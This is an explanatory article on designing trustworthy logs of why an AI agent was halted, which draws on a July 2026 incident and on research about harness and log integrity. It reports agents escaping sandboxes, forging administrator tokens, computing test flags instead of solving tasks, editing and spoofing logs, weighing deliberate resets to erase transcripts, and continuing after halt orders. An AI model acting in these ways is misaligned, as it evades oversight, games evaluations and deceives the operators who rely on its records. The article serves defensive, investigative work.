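# Keeping trustworthy records of why an AI system was halted

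## What a halt record must prove, and to whom

A halt record is the set of log entries that show what stopped an AI system, who or what ordered the stop, when it came, on what evidence, and what was still running. A halt is any event after which the system no longer acts. A person may order one, a monitor or a spending limit may trigger one, or the system may crash. Engineers use halt records to make repairs, and investigators use them to work out who was responsible. The second use is harder because someone may prefer that the record show something else.

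A record of why an AI system was halted can be missing even when other evidence is plentiful. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, during the attack, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote of the cause, "We don't know why." The three outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, but they did not get as far as checking how those runs ended, and a trustworthy log entry giving the cause would have made that search unnecessary.

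### Agents, harnesses and logs

A language model by itself only turns input text into output text. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the harness (the ordinary software that runs the loop) executes it, and the result goes into the model's input for the next step. The harness usually writes the log too, so whoever controls the harness largely controls what the log contains. OpenAI's agents ran their commands inside containers, which are isolated compartments with their own files. Each container sat inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to be a second barrier.

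*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a log as a record of the events within an organisation's computing assets. Each entry in a log describes one event. An agent's main log is its transcript, which lists its commands and their results in order, often with the model's reasoning. The process that produces an entry is its writer, but other people or programs may store and read it. A program with full write access to a log can change or delete any line in it, while a program with append-only access can only add entries.

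### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Three cryptographic tools come up constantly in the protection of logs, and people often credit them with more than they do.

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives an unrelated one, and if the function is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. An investigator who records a log's fingerprint can therefore check later whether the log has changed. But hashing involves no secret, so if the fingerprint is stored next to the log, someone who can replace the log can also replace the fingerprint with a new one that matches.

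A keyed authentication code adds a secret key. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* defines it as a cryptographic checksum that uses a symmetric key to detect both accidental and intentional changes. "Symmetric" means that the same key creates and checks codes, so anyone who can check a code can also forge one. A common construction, described in NIST's *Hash-Based Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, combines the key with a hash function. The protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret. ExploitGym, the hacking test that the July agents were taking, used an HMAC to generate its "flags", the strings an agent had to retrieve to prove it had broken in. Wijk and colleagues report that within hours the agents had worked out the method and the default seed behind it, and could compute the flag for any of their tasks without breaking into anything.

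A digital signature uses two keys: a private key that makes signatures and a public key that only checks them. The owner can give the public key to anyone, so an outside investigator can verify an entry without being able to fake one. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed these exact bytes. It doesn't show that the content is true or that the signer was entitled to use the key. On 13 July the agents stole the key that Artifactory, OpenAI's internal server for software packages, used to sign its access tokens. They used it to forge an administrator token, which the server accepted, according to OpenAI. Signature schemes can also weaken over time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that researchers using an AI model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme built to resist quantum computers, although no system in production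 was affected.

### Seven properties

An investigator needs seven things from a halt record.

- Durability: the entries survive the halt, including a crash at the worst possible moment.
- Integrity: nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the writer wrote them.
- Completeness: every event that should have produced an entry did produce one.
- Truth when written: the entry matched what was actually happening.
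- Reliable order and time: a reader can tell which event came first, and when each took place.
- Attribution: a reader can tell which writer produced each entry.
- Availability: the investigator can obtain the record, in usable form, while it is still of use.

A log can have any one of these and lack another, and the July records supply an example for each.

The agents' message board preserved messages but did not reliably show who wrote them. Agents left notes for one another as directory names in Artifactory's cache. A copy that OpenAI collected on 20 July held more than 70,000 messages and files, many from agents that had stopped on 12 July. But anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off a response it had not intended.

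The agents tried to solve this by signing their messages. By the end of that day, 19 of them had posted public keys and signed 429 messages between them. The signatures provided only limited attribution, because nothing earlier established who owned each key. Wijk and colleagues also found an agent that appeared to act on a signed message without checking the signature. Signing each message protects that message, but it doesn't show whether the record is complete, because somebody can remove a message and its signature together without the other signatures revealing it.

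A log that is intact but false is the most troublesome kind for an investigator, because it passes every check. Some agents broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine and tampered with the process that handled their commands. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST. Nobody had edited that transcript; the harness recorded the false output it received. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain clear evidence of such spoofing. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

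OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with the 96 spoofed transcripts. The two accounts can both be right if OpenAI meant that no stored logs were edited, or if its graders and monitors read a different log from the one the investigators received. It is unclear from either document which explanation is correct. A statement that "the logs were not affected" therefore needs a follow-up question about which logs the speaker means and what counts as "affected".

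An accurate entry can also be lost after it is written. Containers sometimes reset, which erased the recent part of a transcript and the agent's memory of it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they joined the message board. In its reasoning, one agent puzzled over messages on the board that it had evidently written but did not remember sending.

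The transcripts kept events in sequence but did not record clock times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate those times from moments when an agent happened to see the date. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The estimates are good enough for most purposes but much less adequate for a halt, where investigators may need to know whether an operator's stop command came before or after a crash. The relevant entries are also at the end of the transcript, one of the places where the estimates were least reliable. OpenAI's table of key events gives times to the minute but has no entry for the stop of 12 July. That omission is acceptable in a summary but would be a serious defect in a halt record.

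Completeness is harder to check than integrity because the reader has to look for what is missing, and checking one does not establish the other. The investigators could estimate how much was missing from the transcripts only because the board was a second record of the same events. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found the action for 93 messages. For six more they found the agent (or a script it had left running) but not the action, and for one they found nothing. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because many had pieces missing.

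Investigators may also lack access to a record that is nearly complete. Wijk and colleagues could not query OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. They started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which they later found covered roughly 30% of the relevant agent activity. They did not receive a set they could show was close to complete until their third visit, more than two weeks after the first began. METR, the evaluation organisation where two of the three work, has asked for more access in future investigations, including complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In this case the investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

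Having a record does not guarantee that it is unaltered. The investigators had the full copy of the message board, but agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster running Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the board, but they could not rule it out.

### Four levels of adversary

Whether a log has these properties depends on who might try to defeat them. Four levels of access cover most cases with AI systems.

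The weakest adversary is an agent that can act only through its tools. It cannot alter the log, but it can choose the wording of some of the text recorded there. One of the July agents submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", which suggests routine test work. Even a perfect log of that event would contain the misleading title. Such an agent can therefore attack truth when written, and the usual answer is to record what the command did as well as how the agent described it.

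The second level is an agent that can write to the log file. Many of the July agents found logs of their own actions inside their containers, and they commonly edited them. This didn't affect the investigators, because their transcripts came from a separate mechanism that the edits did not reach. The agents mostly suspected this, and one reasoned that the local log was "Not source of truth". If the local logs had been the only record, the edits would have destroyed the evidence.

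An adversary at the third level has administrator rights on the machine. It can stop the writer, set the clock back, replace the logging program with a modified copy and read any secret key in the machine's memory. The spoofed commands came from agents with something close to this power over their own virtual machines. On 19 July, by OpenAI's account, other agents became administrators of a whole cluster of machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Against such an adversary, a log kept on the captured machine can at best protect what it recorded before the capture.

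The fourth is the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the system, when it has a motive to alter the records. It can do so without hacking anything, because it wrote or bought the harness, holds the keys, and decides what outsiders see. Neither account suggests that OpenAI altered its records, and the investigators praised its openness. But they had to trust OpenAI that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed no sign of redaction. The company also set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the published text. That arrangement may satisfy an engineer inside the company, but a regulator, a court, or an injured party such as Hugging Face has less reason to accept it. They need a record they can check without trusting the operator, which in practice means that someone else must hold part of the evidence.

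An agent may gain more access than it started with. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by 9 July an agent had full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. It seems wiser to design the log for the access an agent might gain than for the access it was meant to have.

An accidental fault can do the same damage as any of these adversaries. A full disk loses entries, a wrong clock scrambles their order, and a badly configured export leaves the investigator with a third of the data. The container resets removed the newest part of a transcript, which is the part an agent with something to hide would want removed. One agent considered triggering a reset on purpose to get a clean transcript. So the defences have to handle accidents as well as attacks, and a gap in a log is not by itself evidence of guilt.

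### What "forensic-grade" means

People sometimes call a log "forensic-grade", but there is no single agreed test for the phrase. Scarfone and Souppaya avoid detailed recommendations because, they say, logging needs vary enormously between organisations and change often. Their guide was still a draft when NIST last updated its project page, *Log Management* (2021), in November 2025.

Here, a trustworthy record is one that has the seven properties against a named adversary. Whether a record qualifies depends mostly on which adversary is named, as the July transcripts show. Their integrity held against agents that could edit only the files in their own containers. Truth when written failed in at least 96 cases against agents that had broken into the surrounding virtual machine. The outside investigators had no independent way to test whether the transcripts had the properties against the operator.

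## Deciding what to write down when a system stops

The seven properties protect whatever somebody chose to record. That choice has to come before the halt because some of the most useful facts, such as which commands were still running, are gone within seconds.

### Six origins of a halt

A halt can have six causes. An operator orders it. A monitor or a fixed policy detects something forbidden. The system uses up its budget of money, steps or time. The agent itself stops, either because it marks its task complete or because it refuses to continue. The software crashes. The infrastructure it runs on resets, as the containers did in July.

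Ordinary logs often fail to separate the different reasons a system stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out 30 design decisions, drawn from building one harness and trying ten others by hand. One rule is that every turn (the work between a user's message and the harness handing back control) should end with exactly one recorded reason. The possible reasons include a normal finish, the user pressing Stop, a step limit, a spending cap, a final failure and a safety stop. Joshi's own harness did not fully follow the rule. When the model provider's stream closed without giving a reason, the harness stored the partial reply as complete, so a broken connection looked like a normal finish.

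| Origin | What an ordinary log shows | What else can leave the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Operator order | The last command, then a killed process | A monitor's kill, or a machine out of memory |
| Monitor or policy | A killed process; the alert is in another log | An operator using the same stop function |
| Budget or time limit | A timeout error or a tidy exit | A provider outage, or a finished task |
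| Agent's own decision | A closing message and no more commands | A partial reply stored as complete |
| Software crash | An error trace or a half-written last line | A kill signal that arrived during a write |
| Infrastructure reset | Entries that stop in mid-action | A power cut, or deletion of the newest entries |

Different causes can leave similar traces because a log usually records what happened to the process but not who did it. On Linux, a process that ends with status 137 has usually received signal 9, which kills it immediately. That signal can come from an operator, a monitor, a container platform, or the operating system when memory runs out. Provider errors are ambiguous too. Joshi notes that an overload, a short rate limit and a used-up quota can all return the same status code, although an overload may clear in seconds and a quota may take days to reset. The agents that stopped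 together on 12 July probably had a shared cause, but it could have been an operator's order, a common limit or an infrastructure failure.

Classifying halts afterwards by searching the log's text is unreliable. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether agents withdraw when a server asks them to, and had to discard one automatic classifier that searched for the word "recuse". The word was also part of the test account's name, so the classifier counted an agent as acknowledging a halt that nobody had sent. Counting commands didn't work either. Four agents that clearly withdrew had each run one command, because the login returned the notice and the command's output together.

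It is safer for the component that causes the halt to record the type of halt at that moment. The field for the type has to allow "unknown", or whoever fills it in after a silent stop will have to guess.

### Trigger, cause and the agent's explanation

The trigger is the rule or person that stopped the system, and the cause is the reason the rule fired or the person acted. For example, a spending cap (the trigger) might stop an agent because a faulty tool (the cause) had made it repeat the same request all night. The agent might give a different explanation in its last message, such as that the work is done.

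Software can record the trigger immediately, but the record can be wrong when several limits apply at once. When a provider was overloaded, Joshi's harness displayed a message that it would give up at a ten-minute deadline, but a separate cap on the number of waiting rounds ended the attempt after about 260 seconds. An investigator who relied on the message would blame the wrong limit. The entry should name the limit that stopped the system and give its reading at that moment.

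The cause usually takes longer to establish, so the halt entry can leave it open. An investigator can add it later as a new entry, with their name and the evidence attached. This is less convenient than filling in the original entry, but it preserves the record of what the operator knew at the time.

The agent's explanation needs its own field, marked as the agent's words, because the agent may mislead on purpose or may have received false information. Joshi describes a case in which a stop closes a pending request for approval, and the harness then sends the model the message "denied, do not retry". An honest agent would report that somebody had refused permission, when somebody had actually stopped the run.

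### A precedent in cars

Car makers already have to keep a record of this kind. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. An approved car must carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, a recorder used to determine how the system and the driver interacted. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN treaty register.

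Its definitions separate the main ways automated control ends. In an override, the driver's input takes priority over the system. In a transition demand, the system prompts the driver to take over, either for a planned event such as a motorway exit or an unplanned one such as roadworks. If the driver does not respond, or something fails severely, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure that can bring it to a stop. The definitions also distinguish a severe failure of the lane keeping system from a severe failure of the vehicle, such as a loss of power. A halt record should distinguish a software crash from an infrastructure reset in much the same way.

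The regulation requires a passenger car's recorder to remain readable after an impact of standard test severity, even without the car's main power supply. It also requires "adequate protection against manipulation" but prescribes no method. The recorder must be able to signal to the driving system that it is working, which would be a sensible requirement for an agent's log too. Where national law requires the date and time to be removed, the recorder's output gives the interval between each entry and the crash trigger instead, so an investigator can still put the events in order.

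The recorder used in automated cars is only a partial precedent for AI agents. According to a report on GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party agreed that the recorder's main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, and that liability was a possible use but not the goal. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work on the data for a next-generation recorder, which is also meant to support incident investigation. A car also has only a few modes of control, whereas an agent may have started processes on several machines.

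### An order before the stop and a confirmation after it

The record of a halt needs at least two entries. The writer records the order before anything stops, because the stop may destroy the process that would have recorded it, and adds a confirmation after the system has stopped. If the confirmation is missing, somebody tried to stop the system and the result is unknown. If there is a confirmation but no order, either the system stopped for some other reason or an entry is missing.

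Writing the order must not delay an emergency stop. If the log does not respond within a fraction of a second, the operator should stop the system anyway, then record the order and mark it as late.

The confirmation has to be a separate entry because agents do not always stop when told. Munirathinam gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, a routine server check and sent a halt message after their first or second command. The agents did not stop in any of the 40 runs, and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average. In the 20 runs where the message arrived in the conversation itself, every agent acknowledged it and carried on. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs on the same set-up. When the harness ended the loop itself, all 120 runs across six models stopped. Newer models may well comply more often than these old ones, but an agent's reply that it is stopping still shouldn't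 count as confirmation.

A harness can also report a stop that has not happened. In all three trials, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command and the harness immediately recorded it as "aborted before completion". The command still ran to the end and made its changes, and the harness then exited with status 0, the usual sign of success. In another test, a command with a three-second limit kept running after the harness reported that it had timed out, and held the turn open for 45 seconds. The confirmation should therefore rest on a check of the processes themselves, because the stop function can return while they are still running.

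Some systems halt without an order, and for these cases the log needs heartbeats, which are regular entries that show the system is still running. If heartbeats arrive every ten seconds and the last one came at 14:02:10, the system probably stopped between then and 14:02:20, allowing for delivery delay. Any other entry after the last heartbeat narrows the range. The heartbeat should come from the loop that does the work, since a separate timer could keep sending while the agent hangs. Each heartbeat should also record what the system is waiting for. From outside, a model that reasons silently for minutes looks the same as a provider that has stopped responding, and Joshi's harness may wait three to five minutes before it first tries to reconnect.

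### The fields of a halt record

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the nearest thing to a standard format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. The IETF page for the first version, from March, lists it as an individual draft with no official stream, so it has no formal standing. The August revision expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

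Every entry in the August version has twelve mandatory fields, which cover the agent and its version, the session, the time, the action and its outcome, the agent's level of verified identity, and links to the previous entry. The newest field, "record_phase", records whether the writer made the entry before, during or after the action. Sharif added it because an entry written afterwards cannot show that any check took place beforehand. The table compares the draft with what a halt record needs.

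| Field in a halt record | What it holds | Nearest match in Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | One random identifier shared by all entries about this halt | An identifier for each entry and one for the session |
| Sequence number | A count that rises by one with every entry from a writer | None; links to the previous entry give the order |
| Clock readings | Date and time, plus the machine's time since start-up | Date and time; an outside timestamp is optional |
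| Halt type | One of the six origins, or unknown | "session_end" or "pause", with an optional trigger |
| Issuing identity | The person or program that gave the order | An optional operator identifier |
| Rule and version | The exact rule that fired, with its threshold | An optional policy reference |
| Evidence and its hash | What the issuer relied on, where it is, and its fingerprint | Optional fingerprints of inputs and outputs |
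| Last completed action | The last action with a known result | The last tool response |
| Actions in flight | Actions that had started and not finished | None; a reader looks for calls without responses |
| Child processes | Programs the agent had started | None; entries on delegation name other agents |
| Confirmation | Who checked that activity had ceased, how and when | A closing entry, which requires no such check |

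The entry needs two clock readings, the date and time and the time elapsed since start-up, because someone can set a machine's date and time back. The elapsed time only increases, but it restarts at zero after a reboot, so the entry should also identify the start-up from which it was counted.

Investigators need both a copy of the evidence and its fingerprint. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the entries, for privacy, and requires anyone who wants to retain them to use a separate system. That is reasonable, but if the separate copy is lost, it can't be recovered from the fingerprint. The draft also recommends recording a pseudonym or role instead of the operator's name, so an investigator would need a list connecting the pseudonym to a person.

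Engineers most urgently need the record to show which actions were in progress, because a stopped agent may have left a payment half made. Joshi's rule is to log any action with side effects before it starts. After a crash, the harness then gives each unfinished action a result such as "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Joshi's harness also wrongly labelled actions that had never started as unknown. The record should also list any other agents the agent started and any jobs it launched on other machines, since those jobs may keep running after every local process is dead.

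The draft's main weakness for this purpose is how it handles sessions that end without a closing entry. It calls for a monitoring system to add one with the outcome "failure" and the trigger "crash_recovery", so if an operator cut the power, the log would record a crash. An entry made after the fact should give the type of stop as unknown and name the program that wrote it.

### Decisions not to halt

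A log that contains only halts gives a misleading picture of how an operator uses its power to stop a system. If a monitor raised nine alerts and a person dismissed eight, an investigator needs to see all nine. The log should also include cases where the people in charge discussed a halt and chose to continue, as OpenAI did with a run in June 2026. The entry for a decision not to halt should include the alert, the evidence available at the time, the person who decided, and the reason.

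Sharif's draft covers part of what to record. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, an entry must come before any action that changes something outside the agent, and it must state whether the action was allowed. Storage is a minor obstacle. By the draft's estimate, an agent that produces 10,000 entries a day fills about 10–20 MB. Reviewers' time is scarcer, so it seems reasonable to log routine passes automatically and ask for written reasons only when a person overrules an alert.

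### Authority to resume

The record should also show how the halt ended. If anyone can restart the system without leaving a trace, the order to stop it achieved little. Joshi reports a related hazard, in which a crash-recovery marker survives a deliberate stop and the next restart continues the stopped work. The permission to resume should include the halt's event identifier, so that nobody can use an approval for one halt to lift another.

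*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a format for recording halts, called the Accountability Proof Block. The format assumes a control program that measures how far an agent's behaviour has drifted from a baseline set at start-up, and halts the agent when the drift reaches a threshold. If the drift falls below the threshold within a set period, the halt is "transient" and an automatic recovery routine may lift it. Otherwise the halt is "persistent" and needs a decision from a registered person, because the control program may not change its own baseline.

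The control program first assembles an evidence block, E. It has six fields: a fingerprint of the baseline, the drift measurement, the time, a random event identifier, a fingerprint of the agent's activity up to that time, and a code for the cause. The person then completes a decision block, D, with four fields: identity, decision, reasons and scope. The decision has three possible values. RESUME allows one resumption within the stated scope, DENY permanently bars the action in question, and RECALIBRATE permits a change to the baseline. Finally, the person signs both blocks together:

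signature = Sign(private key, canon(E) ‖ canon(D))

Here "canon" puts each block into a fixed layout, so that every program computes the same bytes, and "‖" joins the two blocks. Because the signature covers both, it becomes invalid if anyone moves the person's approval to different evidence or attaches a different decision to the same evidence. The control program does not have the private key, so it cannot approve its own restart. Fernandez's tamper tests support this.

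For serious decisions, the format allows k-of-n signing. An operator registers n people, and the block is valid only if at least k of them sign the same evidence and decision. If two of three people must sign, a thief who steals one key can't restart the system, even by signing twice.

Fernandez states that the block provides accountability but does not control access. As with any signature, the block's signature still verifies if the decision was malicious or the keys were stolen. A valid block also does not show that its signer had the authority to make the decision.

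The most serious remaining gap is that the control program writes the evidence block, so if an attacker has taken over that program, an honest person may sign a false account of the halt. The activity field also contains only a fingerprint, which is little use to a signer who has not read the activity itself.

A signature doesn't show that a person thought about the decision. Fernandez's main test simulated 3,812 halts. The recovery routine lifted 2,012 of them, so those produced no signed block. The other 1,800 went to a decision step, where a simple software policy decided and signed with the key of a fictional person, "Alice". Under the default thresholds, it chose RESUME all 1,800 times. Under lower thresholds, it chose RESUME 1,037 times, DENY 727 times and RECALIBRATE 36 times for the same halts. Changing the thresholds therefore changed the outcome in more than 40% of these cases,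 yet neither block has a field for the policy or its version.

The standard check in those tests also rejected any block whose evidence was more than 300 seconds old. This stops people from reusing old approvals, but five minutes is little time to investigate a halt. An operator who wants careful decisions would have to widen the window or take a fresh reading before signing.

The block works best as the last entry in a halt record. It has no fields for actions in progress, child processes or confirmation that the agent stopped, so it cannot replace the earlier entries.

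### Example: a halt triggered by a monitor

In this invented case, a monitor on a separate machine stops an agent that is uploading a large archive to an unfamiliar address. The record has three entries: the order, the confirmation and the decision on whether to resume. The sequence numbers jump before the third entry because the monitor's heartbeats fall in between, and an investigator should obtain those too. Fingerprints and signatures are shortened.

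```
ENTRY 1: ORDER (written before the stop)
Event identifier:      halt-7c41e09b
Sequence number:       20817
Date and time:         2026-11-18 14:02:09.120 UTC
Time since start-up:   86,412.407 s (start-up 0093)
System to stop:        records-agent-07, version 2.3.1
Halt type:             monitor or policy trigger
Issuing identity:      network-monitor 4.2 on machine mon-2
Rule and version:      OUT-12, version 3: over 50 MB to an
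                       unlisted address within 60 s
Reading at trigger:    58 MB in 10.8 s
Evidence:              network capture 5521, evidence store B
Evidence hash:         SHA-256 9f3c...e1a7
Last heartbeat:        14:02:05.010 UTC, "uploading"
Last completed action: no. 411, create archive, succeeded
Actions in flight:     no. 412, upload archive
Child processes:       8841 (upload), 8850 (file indexer)
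Agent's explanation:   "Backing up before the migration"
                       (agent's words, unverified)
Cause:                 not yet known

ENTRY 2: CONFIRMATION
Event identifier:      halt-7c41e09b
Sequence number:       20818
Date and time:         2026-11-18 14:02:11.870 UTC
Time since start-up:   86,415.157 s (start-up 0093)
Checked by:            network-monitor 4.2 on machine mon-2
Method:                process list from the host machine;
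                       open network connections
Agent process:         ended 14:02:09.391
Process 8841:          ended 14:02:10.604
Process 8850:          ignored first signal; ended 14:02:11.502
Action no. 412:        outcome unknown; 66 MB had left the machine
Jobs elsewhere:        none found on the two machines checked
Activity ceased:       yes, on the machines checked

ENTRY 3: DECISION ON RESUMING
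Event identifier:      halt-7c41e09b
Sequence number:       21229
Date and time:         2026-11-18 15:10:32.004 UTC
Time since start-up:   90,515.291 s (start-up 0093)
Decision:              DENY
Scope:                 action no. 412 and any repeat of it
Reasons:               owner of the address not identified;
                       archive may contain customer data
Evidence reviewed:     entries 20817 and 20818; capture 5521
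Approval rule:         RESTART-2, version 1: two of three signers
Signed by:             duty-engineer-3 (signature 41d8...07bc)
                       security-lead-1 (signature c2e5...9f10)
Signatures cover:      all three entries
```

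## Choosing who writes the record

In that example the monitor wrote the first two entries, and the people who signed the third relied on them. If the monitor had invented the upload, every hash and signature would still verify.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls any protection that a program computes over its own log a "seal". Examples are a signature and a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. A seal reveals only changes made after an entry is written, so an entry that was false when written still verifies. To demonstrate this, the researchers added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and then modified the harness to write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

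### Logs with a single writer

Deployed harnesses offer outsiders very little to check. Dai and colleagues had an AI model search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that someone could verify without trusting the harness, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept an append-only log that the harness itself wrote. The model had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen frameworks and gave the other one partial credit. The audit needed public source code, so it doesn't cover closed products such as Claude Code.

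Harnesses also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, or uses an argument the harness doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again. It logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs of the unmodified harness with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 logs lacked calls that the model had made, and 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing. SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of them, so they probably did little harm. But the logs look complete, and an investigator who used one to find out what an agent was attempting just before a halt would get an incomplete answer.

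Halts can also leave gaps in the record. In 365 unaltered logs, the researchers found that the harness had failed to record 14 final messages because the run hit its time limit or crashed. They also found a case in which SWE-agent had stored its own text as the model's, and their example is its timeout message. An investigator could easily mistake that timeout for the agent's own decision to stop.

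Careful reading doesn't solve the problem. When Dai and colleagues gave logs to three AI models, the models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74–91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. The researchers then changed one message in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had altered them.

| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Clean logs it called altered |
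|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The researchers refined the alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one. Clumsy tampering would presumably be easier to spot.

Omissions were even harder to detect than false entries. When the researchers asked the models directly whether a log was faithful, Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the honest logs than of the incomplete ones. Stronger models have since appeared and may well catch more false entries, but even a perfect reader can't detect an omission that leaves no trace in the log.

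### A record from outside the harness

A second writer is a process that keeps its own record of the same events and is outside the control of the agent and the harness. Dai and colleagues placed theirs at two points that a harness cannot avoid. A proxy on the model side logged every request and reply. The sandbox on the environment side logged each process that started, each file that changed and, in later runs, each process's exit code.

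They then compared this ledger with the harness's log in both directions. The forward check finds omissions, which are messages in the ledger but not in the log, and the reverse check finds inventions and rewrites, which are messages in the log with no match in the ledger. Both checks match text mechanically, so neither depends on a reader's judgement.

In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed their rules before 84 runs of three harnesses, then altered 66 of the logs. The checks caught 64 of the alterations. On the 84 original logs, the reverse check flagged nothing, and the forward check reported missing content in 15, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped calls from those logs. Every log failed when the researchers compared it with the ledger of a different task, which shows that the rules were not too loose to catch anything. The researchers later tested two more harnesses under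 the same rules. The checks raised no false alarms on 56 unaltered logs and caught 52 of 56 alterations.

Harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the model, and the rules have to list that text as exempt. In an earlier test, the reverse check flagged 37 of 115 clean logs when it used only the exemptions chosen in advance. After the researchers read those logs and extended the list, it flagged one. Adapting the method to a new harness will probably require similar adjustments.

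The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to slip false messages past the reverse check. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine message succeeded, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained the message. A stricter version caught every attempt in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness. In halt records, a copy of an old "all processes ended" entry could hide a failed stop. Giving each halt a new event identifier makes such copies easier to detect.

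A harness can also give the model the same false result that it writes in the log, which puts the falsehood in the model side of the ledger too. Deliberate falsification is a practical concern, because the investigators of the July incident found that agents had tried to tamper with logs. When Dai and colleagues falsified results for both the model and the log, a failed test became a pass in 11 runs, and the exit codes revealed the change in all 11.

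The ledger's most serious gap is the last tool output of a run, which is where a halt investigator most needs a record. That output never goes back to the model, so the proxy has no copy, and the environment side has only the exit code. A mid-task halt often leaves a tool output that never reached the model. The study was also small, with fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, and it did not test halts ordered by a person or a monitor.

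Its design assumes the operator is honest. As a partial safeguard, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls.

### Why no seal can establish completeness

In the aider test, one kind of seal failed to reveal omissions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no seal on the audited party's own entries can reveal them. Zhao's example concerns emails that need a person's approval, but the proof can also be applied, in five steps, to the claim "the agent obeyed every halt order in March".

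1. In one possible world, the operator gave two halt orders in March. The agent obeyed both, and the harness logged both.
2. In another, the operator gave the same two orders and a third, which the agent ignored. The harness did not log the third.
3. The harness's log is identical in both worlds. So are its hashes and signatures, and so is any copy of its log head (the fingerprint of the newest entry) that an outsider holds.
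4. An auditor who reads only this log must therefore give the same verdict in both worlds.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

Stronger cryptography makes no difference, because the third step is true of any seal. Any weak points in the argument are in its assumptions.

The second step assumes that the harness can omit something without leaving a trace, and some systems make this difficult. Haeberlen (2010) presented a virtual machine whose log lets an auditor replay everything the machine did. If the machine misbehaved, any log its owner could produce would diverge from the replay. The prototype detected cheating in an online game. However, a replay requires a trusted copy of the software and a record of all its inputs. For an AI agent, those inputs include model replies and web pages,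 and somebody other than the agent's owner would have to vouch for them. Replay can therefore avoid the proof's conclusion, but agents would still need an outside record.

Zhao also assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents any. The false logs in *Hearsay* violate this assumption. The proof still holds, because a party that can also invent entries is even harder to check. But the violation weakens a companion result, that a single authenticated exception is enough to contradict a claim, because an invented entry could create a false exception. Someone who wants a crash to pass for an orderly stop has a reason to invent a halt order, so the order needs outside evidence as well.

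Zhao's model assumes that independent writers are accurate and outside the audited party's control. In the worked example, they are a mail gateway and an authorization server run by other teams in the same firm. This is enough to protect the record from the agent and the team responsible for it, but not from the firm. The model also assumes that an approval recorded under someone's account came from that person. The administrator token that agents forged in July shows that this assumption can fail.

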